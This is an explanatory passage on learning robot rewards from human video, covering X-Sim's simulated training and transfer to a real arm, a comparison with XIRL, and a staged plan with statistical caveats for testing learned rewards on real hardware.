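1. A person performs the task once in front of a camera that records colour and depth. Software tracks the position and rotation of each object, but X-Sim doesn't need to track the hand.
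2. The researchers scan the scene and objects to build a simulated copy. A simulated arm then learns by reinforcement learning to move the objects through the same series of poses.
3. The trained policy, which has access to the exact simulated state, performs the task many times with varied starting positions, camera angles and lighting. A second policy learns from the successful attempts to choose actions using only images.
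4. The second policy runs on the real arm.

The main part of the reward at time t is

r ∝ −d_pos(s_goal, s_t) − d_rot(s_goal, s_t)

where d_pos and d_rot measure how far the objects are from their next target position and rotation. Once the robot reaches a target, the next pose from the human video replaces it. A separate term rewards the arm for approaching the objects.

This reward does not depend on how the hand looked or moved, so the arm can use a different grasp. It still depends on the path the person chose for the objects. If a person swept three blocks forward together, a gripper could satisfy the reward by moving each block forward a little in turn, although delivering them one at a time would be faster. XIRL's reward uses only the finished scene as its goal, so it doesn't explicitly impose such a path.

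Dan and colleagues tested X-Sim on five tasks with a real Franka arm, running ten trials of each. They report that it improved average task progress by 30% over the alternatives they tested, which included methods that track the person's hand. Task progress gives partial credit for completing stages, which on most tasks are approaching the object, grasping it and finishing. If the stages count equally, a policy that always grasped the object but never finished would score about 67%.

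One version of X-Sim also used ten practice runs on the real arm, including failures. The researchers replayed the same movements in the simulator and trained the policy's encoder to produce similar features for each real image and the matching simulated image. This step doesn't require a person to steer the robot, and it addresses the difference between simulated and real images without changing the reward.

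X-Sim shows that a reward derived from one body can lead to a working policy on a very different real body. But its reward follows a fixed formula, with targets from the video, while XIRL learns its scoring function. The reward also never scores a real attempt by the robot, because all the reinforcement learning happens in simulation. The two hand-tracking baselines use no simulation, so the comparison with them tests the whole system rather than the reward alone.

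An engineer can use a learned reward for a real robot in two ways. One is to train a policy in a simulator and transfer it to the robot, which only requires the reward to work on simulated images. The other is to have the robot practise in the real world, which requires the reward to work on real images of that robot. A reward could do well in one case and fail in the other, so anyone claiming "real-world transfer" should specify where the reinforcement learning took place.

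### From simulation to a small real test

A designer can move from simulation to hardware in stages, so that cheap tests eliminate weak rewards before the expensive ones begin. For a held-out gripper, the stages could be:

1. **Train the gripper in the simulator.** Use each learned reward, with the dense hand-written reward as a control. If the gripper learns with the control but not with a learned reward, that reward fails to transfer even under easy conditions.
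2. **Change the simulator.** First replay recorded commands to check that the simulated gripper moves like the real one. Then vary friction, the weight of the blocks, lighting and camera position, add noise to the block positions, and repeat the training. If two rewards change places under small variations, this rules out a claim that either is reliably better.
3. **Score real recordings.** A person steers the real gripper through successes, near misses and obvious failures, and the frozen rewards score the videos. This can rule out using a reward for practice on the real robot if it cannot tell these attempts apart. It does not rule out using that reward only inside the simulator.
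4. **Run the simulated policies on the real gripper.** Start every policy from the same marked block positions. If a policy that sweeps well in simulation fails here, the designer can no longer claim that this reward and simulator produce a usable robot. The cause could be the images, the contact physics or the control system, so the failure does not by itself condemn the reward.
5. **Train the real gripper on a few of the rewards.** Give every reward the same starting policy and number of practice attempts, and have a person who doesn't know which reward was used judge the final attempts. Clear reversals between the real and simulated rankings would rule out relying on the simulator to choose between these rewards for this robot and task.

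Each reward should go through both settings in the last stage, even if it did badly in simulation. A designer who dropped every reward that did badly couldn't discover that a good one had been ranked too low. If the budget is too small to test every reward, the designer can include the one that did best in simulation, a close competitor and one that did poorly. Training in simulation for this stage should also start from the same partly trained policy, because a difference in starting skill could by itself change the ranking.

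Comparing two policies on real robots can give the wrong result if each policy gets only a few attempts. If their true success rates are 75% and 50%, and each gets ten attempts, the worse policy will equal or beat the better one about 17% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about 55 attempts per policy. These attempts compare only the two finished policies, so comparing the rewards also takes repeated training runs.

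Testing more rewards makes it less likely that a simulator ranks them correctly by chance. A random ranking would be right half the time for two rewards, one time in six for three, and one time in 24 for four. A designer limited to short training runs may therefore learn more about the simulator from four rewards than from two, provided that the rewards' real success rates differ enough to measure.
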